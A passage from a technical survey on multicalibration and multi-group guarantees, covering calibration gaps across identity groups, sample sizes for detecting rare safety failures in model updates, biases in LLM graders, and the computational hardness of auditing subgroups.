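A good overall figure can hide problems in particular groups. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, trained a classifier on 160,000 online comments and tested it on 20,000 others. The classifier's overall calibration error was 1.3 points. For comments that mentioned one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, the error was 2.9 to 13.4 points higher than for comments that mentioned none. A standard remedy, which stretches or shrinks all scores by the same factor, made no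 difference.

Some of that gap is probably noise. The test set had only 83 comments mentioning Jewish people, the group with the largest gap. Surana sorted those comments into 15 score ranges, leaving so few in each that even a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an error of several points.

Surana also retrained the classifier with extra weight on rare groups. The new version was better at ranking harmless comments about all eight identities below toxic ones. But it gave toxicity scores above 99% to between 2.5% and 4.3% of the harmless comments about white people, Muslims and gay people, or at most about ten comments in any one group. The original classifier gave none of these comments a score that high. A website that automatically deleted everything above 99% would have started deleting harmless comments about these groups after an update meant to make the classifier fairer.

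Fedorova and colleagues tested multicalibration on BeaverTails, a collection of requests and responses that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Qwen3-8B reasoned about each stored response and then gave a probability that it was unsafe. The researchers corrected these probabilities by topic, and then also by features of the written reasoning, such as whether it described a concrete way the response could cause harm. They used 15,461 examples and kept 4,680 for the final evaluation. The table shows the square roots of their calibration errors, which give typical gaps.

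| Groups used for calibration | Squared error | Typical gap, average topic | Typical gap, worst topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.166 | 22 points | 74 points |
| Topics | 0.107 | 10 points | 26 points |
| Topics and 10 reasoning features | 0.106 | 10 points | 25 points |
| Topics and 15 reasoning features | 0.102 | 10 points | 33 points |

Calibrating by topic produced most of the improvement. The version in the last row has the lowest squared error, but its worst topic is further off than when calibrating by topic alone. The margins of error are wide enough that this difference could be chance. Even so, a developer who chose the version with the best average would have chosen the one whose worst topic was further off.

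Listing groups by hand is laborious. *MCGrad* instead searches the available features for groups whose scores are miscalibrated. Meta uses it on hundreds of models of many kinds. In live trials, it beat Platt scaling, which fits a single correction curve for everyone, on 24 of 27 models.

### Confidence scores

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying multicalibration to language models' confidence in their answers. Language is an obvious choice of group. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) covers eight model families and more than 100 languages, and reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages. Models trained mainly on English, such as Llama 3, were well calibrated only in English. Aya, a model built to be multilingual, was overconfident in every language, including English. Treating languages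 equally is therefore no evidence that a model is well calibrated in any of them.

In *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) grouped programming problems by complexity, length and programming language. They tested three models on three benchmarks, using a skill score that is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average success rate. Multicalibration scored 0.37 higher than ordinary calibration and 1.03 higher than the models' raw confidence. Since the score cannot exceed 1, the raw confidence must have scored below 0, which is worse than always predicting the average.

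A single score doesn't suit a long answer that is partly right. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2025) instead calibrate a score for each claim in a generated biography, within groups such as biographies of women and biographies of men.

### Counting rare failures

Serious safety failures are rare, so a developer may test thousands of prompts without seeing one. If a model fails on 0.1% of responses, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent responses is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 responses can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

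Fifty languages and 20 subjects make 1,000 combinations. If the developer needs 3,000 responses for each combination, that is three million in total. If the groups are single languages and single subjects rather than combinations, 150,000 responses are enough, because each response counts towards both its language and its subject.

Requiring no failures in all 1,000 combinations would also block almost any model. To have an 80% chance of no failures in three million responses, a model would have to fail less than once in 13 million responses. A developer who allows a few failures per group needs more responses to support the same 0.1% limit.

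These figures limit the failure rate of one model. Comparing two models takes more data. Suppose both fail on 0.1% of prompts, independently of each other, and the tolerance is 0.1 points. The difference in their scores has a variance of 2 × 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.002. For an 80% chance of passing one group at the 5% level, the normal approximation gives

n = 0.002 × (1.645 + 0.84)² / 0.001² ≈ 12,400

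paired prompts. Each model would fail about 12 times, and the new one would pass only if it had no more than about four extra failures. With counts this small the approximation is rough, so the final decision needs an exact test.

A tolerance of 0.1 percentage points lets the failure rate double here. Cutting the tolerance to 0.01 points would require 100 times as many prompts, or about 1.2 million for a single group.

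Pairing helps less than it does for ordinary accuracy, because independent failures rarely fall on the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues give the general formula in which the variance falls as the two models' scores become more correlated. If half of each model's failures were on prompts where the other also failed, the requirement would drop to about 6,200.

A developer may be able to afford to generate millions of responses but not to have people read them all. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that samples content with unequal probabilities, weights the results to correct for this, and breaks the daily estimates down by segment. Such sampling can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. For example, if a classifier flags 2% of responses and these contain 90% of the failures, a developer who divides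 labels optimally between flagged and unflagged responses needs only about a fifth as many as a simple random sample would for the same precision. Some unflagged responses must still be labeled to find out what the classifier misses.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Developers often use another language model to grade the responses. Suppose the grader catches every real failure but also wrongly flags 1% of acceptable responses, independently for the two models. Each model then appears to fail about 1.1% of the time, and most of those apparent failures are false alarms. The variance of the difference rises to about 0.0217, so the developer needs about 134,000 prompts instead of 12,400. If the same prompts cause false alarms for both models, many of the errors cancel and the increase is smaller.

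False alarms are a worse problem when they are more common for one model than for the other. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 1.0% of the old model's acceptable responses and 1.1% of the new model's. The measured failure rate then rises by 0.1 points even if the true rate hasn't changed. That rise equals the whole tolerance, so a harmless update has a 5% chance of passing instead of 80%. If the grader is instead more lenient with the new model by the same amount, a real rise of 0.1 points doesn't appear in the measured rate. A model at the edge of the tolerance then passes 80% of the time instead of 5%, and a larger test set makes it even more likely to pass.

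Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger distortion when two language models graded answers to biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind with one grader and 11.5 points behind with the other. Both graders were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Gemma's than when they were Qwen's. The two models came from different companies, and two versions of one model would probably differ less.

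A standard formula corrects for grading errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives it in a form that, applied to failures, is

true rate = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share of responses that the grader flags, q₁ is the share of real failures it flags, and q₀ is the share of acceptable responses it passes. People have to label some responses to estimate q₀ and q₁. If the developer estimates them once and uses them for both models, the correction can make matters worse. In Fiedler's biology test, a shared correction changed the 12.7-point deficit to 33.0 points. A method that used human labels for each model separately got the direction right, but put Gemma's lead at about 14 points instead of 4.8.

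For rare failures, the formula also requires a very precise estimate of the false-alarm rate q₀. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 responses that people have labeled acceptable. Having people check only the responses the grader flags requires less labeling. In a test with 12,400 prompts, the grader would flag about 270 of the 24,800 responses, and removing the false alarms by hand brings the required number of prompts back to 12,400. The reviewers should not know which model wrote each response.

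Checking the flagged responses doesn't reveal failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches only 40% of failures in some language, a real increase of 0.2 points appears as 0.08 and falls within the tolerance. This may happen in the groups that most need protection, since a grader that handles a language poorly may miss failures in it.

Multicalibration can also reduce a grader's biases. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each known bias as miscalibration on a group of comparisons, such as those where one answer is longer. Length bias matters for updates because retraining can change the length of a model's answers. The method corrected a language model's predictions of which of two answers people would prefer. Across five datasets, it cut the median error linked to answer order by about 64%, to answer length by 60%, and to whether an answer came from the grader's own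 model family by 46%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average.

The method does not require naming these biases in advance, but naming them reduced the errors further. The guarantees are weaker for rare groups. One of the datasets consists of safety-related prompts, but the experiment used labels for which answer was more helpful, so it does not show that the method makes a grader better at recognising harm.

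The grader's error rates can also change with the mix of prompts. *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs* (Linder, Leeper and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual correction becomes biased when the population changes, while multicalibrated scores can remain unbiased. The tests included political texts from four countries. The calibration data must cover the ways in which the populations differ, so a grader checked only on English needs labels in other languages too. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) addresses the resulting shortage of labels by combining a few good labels for each subgroup with many measurements that are easier to obtain.

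### Repeated answers to the same prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe response once and a harmful one the next time. Each prompt therefore has a probability of failure, and one response is a single sample. Zhang and colleagues point out that even the old model's responses will differ if the developer generates them twice.

Using more prompts is more informative than generating many responses to each one. Suppose 1% of prompts produce a failure 10% of the time and the rest never do, for an average failure rate of 0.1%. With one response to each of 3,000 prompts, the chance of seeing no failures is 5%. With ten responses to each of 300 prompts, it is 14%, because the sample may contain few or none of the risky prompts. The developer should treat the prompt as the unit of analysis and average the results across its responses.

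A low rate of harmful responses can still mean a high risk for frequent users. Someone who receives 1,000 responses, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, has a 63% chance of receiving at least one harmful response.

### Test prompts and real users

All these calculations assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts in each group. Safety teams often write the test prompts themselves, and these may be blunter than what real users type. A model can respond well to "I want to hurt myself" and badly to someone who mentions, in the middle of a question about rent, that nothing matters any more. Passing a test made of blunt prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model handles indirect ones well.

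Calibration is particularly sensitive to how common harmful prompts are. Suppose a safety classifier is calibrated on a test set in which half the prompts are harmful. If only 1% of real prompts are harmful, but harmful and harmless prompts otherwise look the same as in the test set, a score of 90% corresponds to about an 8% chance that a prompt is harmful. A developer who blocked everything above 90% could end up blocking mostly harmless requests.

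Fedorova and colleagues measured the effect of a mismatch by calibrating Qwen3-8B's confidence on one set of questions and testing it on another. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the uncorrected scores had a squared error of 0.233. Calibrating by topic on other MMLU questions reduced the error to 0.127, but calibrating by topic on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, raised it to 0.432. Adding the reasoning features reduced the error to 0.269, which was still worse than no correction. However, calibrating with both topics and reasoning features beat the uncorrected scores in eleven of the twelve pairings of different question sets.

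Real prompts also depend on which model people are using. Someone whose request is refused may rephrase it or give up. Teenagers who find that a new model treats them more cautiously may stop mentioning their age, and the group "users who state that they are under 18" would then contain different people after the update.

People who want harmful help have the strongest reason to adapt, and this biases the comparison in the new model's favour. Many test sets include prompts collected because the old model failed on them. Suppose a developer has 200 such prompts, and the new model is just as weak but on different ones. The old model fails on all 200 and the new one on few of them, so the update looks like a large improvement. The test set lacks the prompts that would expose the new model's weaknesses because nobody has had a chance to look for them. Testers can search for failures in both models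 with equal effort before release, but the resulting failure rates depend on what those testers tried, and a random-sampling guarantee does not cover what other people will try later.

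## How much data the guarantees need

Checking one finished model on a short list of groups takes the least data. Fewer than a thousand test examples per group can be enough when the two models being compared usually agree. Checking the model on every group in a large family takes more, because some group is likely to have a misleading sample. Learning a model that meets a guarantee takes the most, at least when the guarantee is multicalibration.

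The calculation for a short list is the starting point for the other two. Take the change in a group's loss, weighted by prevalence: μ(g) × [L(new, g) − L(old, g)]. Each test example contributes the difference between its two losses if it belongs to the group and zero if it doesn't, so the weighted change is an average of numbers between −1 and 1. Globus-Harris and colleagues use a standard inequality which shows that the measured average is within η of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, when

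n ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / η²

To cover K groups at once, the developer replaces δ with δ/K. With η = 0.01 and δ = 5%, one group needs about 74,000 examples in total and a million groups need about 350,000. Precision matters much more than the number of groups, because halving η quadruples the requirement while K enters the formula only through its logarithm.

### Every group in a large family

A family such as "everyone between two ages" contains infinitely many groups, so there is no finite K to put in the formula. But many of these groups contain exactly the same people from a test set. Among 1,000 people of different ages, age ranges can pick out only 500,501 different sets, compared with 2^1000 for unrestricted groups, because the youngest and oldest members of an age range determine everyone else in it.

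The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set of inputs such that, for every subset, some group in the family contains those inputs and none of the others in the set. Groups with a single cutoff, such as "over 60", have a VC dimension of 1, as *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) notes. A cutoff can include or exclude any one person, but given two people aged 40 and 50, no cutoff includes the younger and leaves out the older. Age ranges have dimension 2, since no range includes people aged 30 and 50 but leaves out someone aged 40. Groups that combine an age range with an income range have dimension 4.

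On n examples, a family with VC dimension d picks out at most about (2.7n/d)^d different sets. The logarithm of that number is roughly d times a slowly growing term, so d takes over the role that the logarithm of K played for a list. Globus-Harris and colleagues state the resulting requirement, up to constants and logarithmic factors, as

n ≈ (d + log(1/δ)) / η²

With this many examples, the measured weighted change is within η of its true value for every group in the family at once. In their version, d is the sum of the dimensions of the family of groups and the class of candidate models. When both models are already fixed, d includes only the dimension of the family of groups.

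If the VC dimension is infinite, no test set is large enough for every possible population. *Indexability, concentration, and VC theory* (2010) states that the measured shares of all the sets in a family converge to the true ones, whatever the population, if and only if the dimension is finite. For example, the family of all possible groups contains, for any test set, a group made up of the test examples that the new model got right and all the untested inputs that it would get wrong. The new model's measured accuracy on that group is 100%, but its accuracy on new members is zero.

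### Why multicalibration takes more data

The results on learning a multicalibrated model divide each group into cells of members who receive the same prediction. For each cell, they measure the gap between the prediction and the average outcome. A group's error is the sum of these gaps, each weighted by the cell's share of all inputs, and the model's error ε is the largest group error. The average gap within a group g can therefore be as large as ε/μ(g), where μ(g) is the group's share of all inputs.

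Ordinary calibration takes about ε⁻² examples. A model that predicts the overall average for everyone is calibrated, so the learner only has to estimate one number. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), released in April, proves that multicalibration takes about ε⁻³ when the number of groups may grow as the required precision increases. At ε = 0.01, that is a million examples instead of 10,000. (These rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show how the requirement grows and are no guide to the exact number of examples to collect.)

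The proof that no method can do better uses a simple kind of data. Suppose patients fall into 100 equally large bands, and the true risk rises from band to band. Each band's risk is one of two values about a percentage point apart, and the learner doesn't know which. If there were no group requirements to meet, the learner could predict the average risk for everyone.

A few well-chosen groups rule this out. Because risk rises steadily, any prediction v is too high for the bands below some point on the scale and too low for the bands above it. Errors can cancel only in a group that mixes the two sides. The paper constructs a family of groups whose number grows only as a power of log(1/ε), and shows that weighted combinations of them can approximate a split at any point on the scale. Errors that cancel across the population therefore appear as calibration error in at least one of the groups.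 A model with low multicalibration error must be close to the true risk in most bands, so the learner has recovered almost the whole risk curve. Telling apart two risks that differ by one percentage point takes about 1/0.01² = 10,000 patients, so doing it in each of 100 bands takes about a million.

The same paper gives a method that achieves this rate. It goes through the examples one at a time, adjusts its predictions after each outcome, and uses only K evenly spaced prediction values. For each new input, the finished model randomly picks one of the prediction rules the method used along the way. Rounding to K values adds an error of about 1/K, and spreading n examples over K values leaves noise of about √(K/n). The two are equal when K is about n^(1/3), which makes the total error about n^(−1/3). Reaching an error of ε therefore takes about ε⁻³ examples.

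When a model makes a random choice at prediction time, two patients with identical records can get different scores. This randomness is also hard to remove. Suppose half of all inputs are identical and have a risk of 0, and the other half are identical and have a risk of 1. A model that randomly gives the first kind a score of 1/3 two times out of three and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second kind, is perfectly calibrated. Fixing one of those two scores for each kind destroys the calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, June 2026) solved this by using the data on inputs that appear repeatedly. The more often an input appears, the closer its score must be to its own observed average, so fixing the score harms calibration less.

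The fixed model needs about (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² examples, where |G| is the number of groups. At ε = 0.01, the first term in the brackets is 100, while the second, a natural logarithm, is only about 14 for a million groups.

### Earlier methods and short lists

Earlier papers measured multicalibration error in different ways. Both the April paper and Noarov and Roth convert their guarantees to a common measure, which gives the rates below.

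| Method | Rate | Examples at ε = 0.1 | Examples at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original patching algorithm | ε⁻⁷ | 10 million | 100 trillion |
| Best fixed model before 2026 | ε⁻⁶ | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| First methods that learn one example at a time | ε⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Best current methods | ε⁻³ | 1,000 | 1 million |
| Ordinary calibration only | ε⁻² | 100 | 10,000 |

The rates for the older methods are proven to be enough, but the methods may need far less data. The 2023 boosting method's rate converts to ε⁻¹⁰, or ten billion examples even at ε = 0.1, yet companies use boosting for multicalibration on ordinary datasets.

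When the number of groups is small and fixed, the number of examples needed again grows as ε⁻². A set of |G| groups divides the inputs into at most 2^|G| combinations of memberships, and the learner can predict the average outcome in each one, which takes up to 2^|G|/ε² examples in total. At ε = 0.01, that is up to 80,000 examples for three groups, 640,000 for six, and about ten million for ten, which is more than the general method needs.

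Nested groups are easier to handle because they form fewer combinations. For example, fifty towns inside ten regions make only 50 combinations. *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* uses this nesting to train a separate model for each of the smallest groups.

For an update, the developer also has to split each combination by the old model's predictions, because a multicalibrated model can still be worse than the old one. Three groups and ten possible old predictions make 80 cells, which raises the requirement from 80,000 examples to 800,000.

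### Linked predictions and very large families

The ε⁻³ rate also holds for some other predicted quantities, including quantiles when outcomes aren't too concentrated around single values. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, August 2026) extended the theory to quantities that depend on one another. Variance, for example, can't be multicalibrated by itself, but it can be if the model also predicts the mean, because inputs with different means then fall into different cells.

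The extra cells require more data. With k linked quantities, each predicted at about 1/ε levels, there are about (1/ε)^k cells, and each needs about 1/ε² examples, for a total of about ε^−(k+2). Predicting a quantile together with the average of the outcomes beyond it takes about ε⁻⁴ examples. A hospital that wanted multicalibrated predictions of the mean, variance and skewness of patients' length of stay would need about ε⁻⁵ examples, which is 100,000 at ε = 0.1 and ten billion at ε = 0.01.

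The methods that achieve the best rates work through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a family such as all small decision trees over a patient's record. A learner can instead call an optimisation oracle, an existing training program that takes weighted examples and returns the group that fits them best. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, October 2026) showed that this takes about d/ε³ examples, compared with 1/ε³ + d/ε² for a learner that can list the whole family. With d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner needs about 100 million examples with the oracle and two million if it can list the family.

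Okoroafor also proved that the extra data is unavoidable when d is at least about 1/ε and the learner makes a reasonable number of calls. In the hard case, a few groups would reveal the model's errors, but the family also contains a huge number of random groups. At least one random group always fits the learner's query as well as the revealing groups do, so the program never returns a revealing one.

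Measuring the multicalibration error of an existing model takes about (d + m)/ε² examples, where m is the number of different scores the model gives. With d and ε as before, a model with ten scores needs 1.1 million examples. For a model with about 1/ε scores, measuring the error takes as many examples as learning a multicalibrated model by listing the family. Data may not be the main obstacle, since Okoroafor shows that computing the error can be infeasible even for families where finding the best-fitting group is quick.

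### A group with 1% of the inputs

Suppose a group makes up 1% of inputs and the developer will accept an error of r = 0.05 within it. The rates above apply to errors weighted by prevalence, so the developer must set ε at 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The leading terms are then 1/ε² = 4 million and 1/ε³ = 8 billion. For a group that makes up half of inputs, ε would be 0.025 and the same terms would be 1,600 and 64,000.

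The larger figures are for a stricter guarantee than the developer asked for. Setting ε at 0.0005 for every group also limits the error across the whole population to 0.05 percentage points, a hundredth of the five points allowed in the small group.

Tosh and Hsu prove a bound that avoids this. It holds for every group and candidate model at once, and the possible error in a group's measured loss is at most

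9 × √(D / #(g))

where #(g) is the number of examples that belong to the group, and D grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and models that the data can tell apart. Ignoring 9 and D, an error of 0.05 takes 1/0.05² = 400 members of the group. One input in 100 is a member, so that means 40,000 random examples instead of 4 million. The saving arises because 99 of every 100 examples contribute exactly zero to the weighted average, which therefore varies much less than the simpler bound allows for.

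*An adaptive nearest neighbor rule for classification* (2019) compares the two kinds of bound. The classical bound is useful only for groups that make up at least about √(d/n) of the population. With d = 10 and n = 100,000 examples, that threshold is 1%, so a group needs about 1,000 members in the sample before the bound is useful.

A similar correction should apply to multicalibration. In the April paper's proof, the error that builds up during learning depends on the number of examples in each group. The step that turns the result into a finished model uses a looser inequality than the one the paper uses for other measures of error. With the tighter inequality, the leading term for this group would be 1/0.05³ = 8,000 members, or 800,000 random examples instead of 8 billion. The worst case can't require much less data than that, because the bands of rising risk could all lie inside the small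 group.

Adding the old model's predictions to the list further increases the amount of data needed. If the old model gave ten different scores, those scores would divide the 1% group into slices of about 0.1% each. Guaranteeing an average gap of five points within every slice would then take about ten times as many examples, or eight million.

### Matching the old model costs less

A developer who only wants each group's loss to stay close to that of the best available model doesn't need multicalibration. The table gives the leading terms for the same group, with r = 0.05 and μ = 0.01, assuming no listed group is smaller.

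| Method | Leading term | Random examples |
|---|---|---|
| Rothblum and Yona | 1/(μr⁸) | 2.6 trillion |
| Prepend | 1/(μ²r³) | 80 million |
| Tosh and Hsu's second algorithm | 1/(μr²) | 40,000 |
| Same goal, if some candidate is perfect on each group | 1/(μr) | 2,000 |

Tosh and Hsu's second algorithm pairs every group with every candidate model and gives each pair a weight. It then goes through the training examples in order. A pair is "awake" when the input belongs to its group and "asleep" otherwise. While a pair is awake, its weight rises or falls according to how well its model does. For a new input, the finished predictor picks one of the awake pairs at random, favouring those with large weights. Because a pair's weight changes only on examples from its own group, the number of those examples determines how quickly the good pairs stand out.

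Sun, Chzhen and colleagues (2026) show in *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* that the simpler approach, training a separate model for each combination of group memberships, does badly when there are many groups. The data that the weighting method needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. They also prove that no method can avoid this growth in general.

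Squared error has a similar shortcut. In the earlier formula for the fall in a group's squared error, the only term that can be negative is twice the average of (h − f)(f − y), where h is the old prediction and f the new one. Calibration in every joint cell makes that average zero in each cell, but it only needs to be near zero across the whole group, which is one condition per group. Noarov and Roth show that a fixed model can satisfy any finite list of N such conditions, each to within ε, with about log(N)/ε² examples. No listed group's squared error then rises by more than 2ε/μ(g).

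They also reach the ε⁻² rate for omniprediction and for panprediction, a version that holds within each group. The additional factor of 1/ε is therefore needed for calibration itself, which lets people read scores as probabilities in every listed group.

*Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, November 2026) studies a compromise that requires calibration over the whole population and the right average prediction in each group. This takes about ε^(−5/2) examples if the model may choose its scores at random, or about 100,000 at ε = 0.01. A model that can't randomize its scores needs at least about twice as many at that precision. The compromise can replace multicalibration in several applications, but errors can still cancel within a group, so it doesn't by itself stop an update from making a group worse off.

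### Sampling the group directly

If a developer can recognise the group's members before labelling them, random sampling wastes most of the labels. To get 400 labelled members of the 1% group, the developer can collect 40,000 unlabelled inputs, apply g to each one, and label only the members. This takes 400 labels instead of 40,000.

Oversampling saves fewer labels as the list of groups grows. A hundred separate groups of 1% each would need 400 labels apiece, or 40,000 in total, which is as many as a random sample would need. Developers also can't oversample a group they haven't listed. For a large family of groups, they have to return to random sampling and accept weak guarantees for the small ones.

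The developer must also undo the oversampling when calculating other averages. If half the labelled examples come from the 1% group, each of its members should count for 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 in the overall average and every other example for 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Groups that overlap with the oversampled one need the same correction. If the developer oversamples people over 80 and rural residents are another listed group, the rural sample will contain too many people over 80, and without the weights, its average loss will mostly reflect theirs. Unequal weights also make an average noisier, so oversampling one group can reduce the precision for another.

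### Ordinary data

The ε⁻³ rate comes from requiring the method to work on every possible population, including one designed to defeat it. In the hard example, the risk in one band gives no information about the hidden choice in the next. In real data, similar groups usually have related outcomes. We can learn much about 62-year-olds from the outcomes of 61-year-olds, and a model that uses this needs fewer examples of each.

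Sun and colleagues find that multi-group learning is faster for a group when one of the candidate models makes the best possible yes/no prediction for every member and the true probability of a "yes" is never close to 50%. If that probability is always below 30% or above 70%, a wrong choice adds at least 40 points to the error rate on the inputs it affects, so it takes fewer examples to detect. The group's excess loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, and the leading term for the 1% group falls from 40,000 examples to 2,000. The developer doesn't need to know which groups meet the conditions, because the same algorithm learns quickly on those that do and at the usual rate on the rest.

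These conditions are hard to relax. Sun and colleagues show that learning can remain slow even if the best candidate clearly beats the others on the group as a whole. A clear lead speeds up learning only if it also holds within each combination of memberships inside the group.

A developer can rarely verify such conditions in advance. But they can train a model on part of the data and run the release test on the rest, because the test's error limit doesn't depend on how they trained it. In the earlier experiment on safety labels, calibrating on only about 10,800 examples more than halved the typical gap in the average topic. Nobody could have predicted that result from a worst-case rate, but the held-out examples were enough to measure it.

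## Which groups can be found and checked

If every set of inputs counts as a group, almost no update can pass. Suppose a new model fixes 5% of the old model's answers and breaks another 5%. The inputs whose answers it breaks form a group, and accuracy on that group falls from 100% to zero. Even changing the starting weights breaks some answers, so nearly every retrained model will have a group like this. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make the same point about a single model in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. They note that anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassifies.

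Even a developer who knows about such a group can't send its members back to the old model, because nobody can tell whether a new input belongs to the group without already knowing the right answer. A useful guarantee therefore has to leave such groups out.

A short list of familiar groups has the opposite problem. The table shows how a hypothetical update changes accuracy, in percentage points, for four groups of equal size.

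| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +8 | −8 | 0 |
| White | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A developer who checks race and sex separately would find no change, although half the population has lost eight points. Kearns and colleagues call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering". Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) describe a precedent for it in American law in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, five Black women argued that the company's seniority system discriminated against Black women. The court did not let them sue on behalf of that combined group, partly because the judge worried about how many protected classes might follow.

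### Searching a large family

With ten yes/no attributes, a developer can check every combination. For each attribute, a group can require "yes", require "no" or ignore it, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 groups. Forty attributes make about 12 quintillion, so the developer needs a way to find the worst-affected group without checking them all. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can do this quickly on every population. Their result covers both combinations of yes/no attributes and "halfspaces", groups defined by a weighted sum of features and a cutoff.

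The proof links auditing to agnostic learning, the task of finding the rule in a given class that best fits a set of labels, even if no rule fits them well. Kearns and colleagues study rates of acceptance and of false positives, but the link also applies to model updates. Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 test examples, and the new model breaks 500 answers and fixes 500. One group contains 300 of the breaks and 200 of the fixes. A rule that guesses "broken" for the group's members and "fixed" for everyone else is right 300 + 300 = 600 times. Conversely, any rule that is right 600 times picks out a group with 100 more breaks than fixes. The group with the largest net loss therefore gives the rule that best predicts which disagreements are breaks, so finding one is as hard as finding the other.

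Computing time is a bigger obstacle than data. In *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025) look for the combination of attributes whose share differs most between two sets of examples, such as the answers an update broke and those it fixed. Their theorem shows that with ten attributes, about 78,000 examples from each set are enough to keep the largest measured difference within five percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence. With twenty attributes, about 142,000 are enough, even though the number of groups rises to 3.5 billion.

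In practice, developers use search methods that often work but are not guaranteed to be fast or to succeed. Kearns and colleagues point out that ordinary learning methods regularly solve problems that are hard in the worst case, and that any method that learns well on a dataset can also audit it. In a dataset on communities and crime, they used linear regression to search for badly served groups defined by 18 attributes. Němeček and colleagues use mixed-integer optimisation, in which general-purpose software rules out many combinations at once. *humancompatible.detect* (2025) packages their method in a toolkit that can also check one named group against a tolerance.

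These searches are better at finding harm than at ruling it out. If one finds a group that seems to have lost ten points, the developer can check the loss by scoring that group on fresh examples, however the search found it. If a search finds nothing, the group may not exist or the search may have missed it. The toolkit's documentation describes the group it returns as guaranteed to have the largest difference on datasets of practical size. Hsu and colleagues are more cautious about this kind of software, warning that rounding errors and the shortcuts that make commercial solvers fast can lead a solver to wrongly report that no solution exists.

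The same difficulty affects the confidence bounds of Cherian and Candès. To certify an infinite family of groups, an auditor must search it to confirm that no group's bound exceeds the tolerance.

### What assumptions about the population buy

The hardness result assumes the population could be anything, including one designed to defeat the search. Hsu and colleagues asked whether auditing becomes easier when the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). They studied groups called halfspaces, such as all applicants for whom twice age minus income (both suitably scaled) is above some cutoff, and looked for ones whose acceptance rate differs from the average.

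One method works when the dividing line passes through the centre of the population, so that every group contains half of it. If the acceptance rate in the worst such group is 12 points from the average and the method's error is set at two points, the method finds a group at least ten points from the average. For any fixed error, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, but the exponent grows as the permitted error shrinks. Even if the exponent were only one divided by the error, 20 features and an error of 0.1 would require 20^10 steps, or about ten trillion.

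Hsu and colleagues show that when the cutoff can be anywhere, even with Gaussian features, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to find a group with even a small fraction of the worst group's disparity, or to tell whether an unfairly treated group exists. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, extend these limits to groups of exactly half the population. Their result rules out a polynomial-time method whose error shrinks fast enough as the number of features grows, which is consistent with the 2024 method because that method handles a fixed error.

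Both papers assume that it is hard to solve "learning with errors", the problem of recovering secret numbers from equations whose answers are slightly wrong. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers depends on the same assumption. The assumption survived a recent challenge from AI-generated results about attacks on such encryption, which Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*. A panel of cryptographers found that the results gave conventional computers no new way to break the widely used schemes, and gave quantum computers no advantage against the simpler, less structured schemes.

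These theorems describe what happens as the number of features grows, so they give little information about an audit with 20 features. The positive result is also narrow, because sex, language and diagnosis don't follow a bell curve, though age and income may roughly do so after rescaling. Hsu and colleagues note that an auditor can test whether the data have the properties the method needs. They leave open whether such properties also make it easier to search combinations of attributes, which auditors use more naturally than weighted sums.

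### Groups that nobody recorded

A search also requires knowing who belongs to each group. Hospitals and lenders often don't record race, or can't share it with the people who build their models. Auditors then use a proxy group based on predicted membership. *Learning With Multi-Group Guarantees For Clusterable Subpopulations* (Dai, Haghtalab and Zhao, 2024) mentions a well-known method that estimates race from a person's name and neighbourhood.

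Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, show how to limit a model's calibration error on the true group using only the proxy. They need two datasets from the same population. One has features and outcomes but no group membership, and the other has features and membership but no outcomes. The second dataset is used to train the proxy ĝ and measure its error rate, err(ĝ), which is the share of all people it puts on the wrong side. For a model f with overall squared error MSE(f), the bound is

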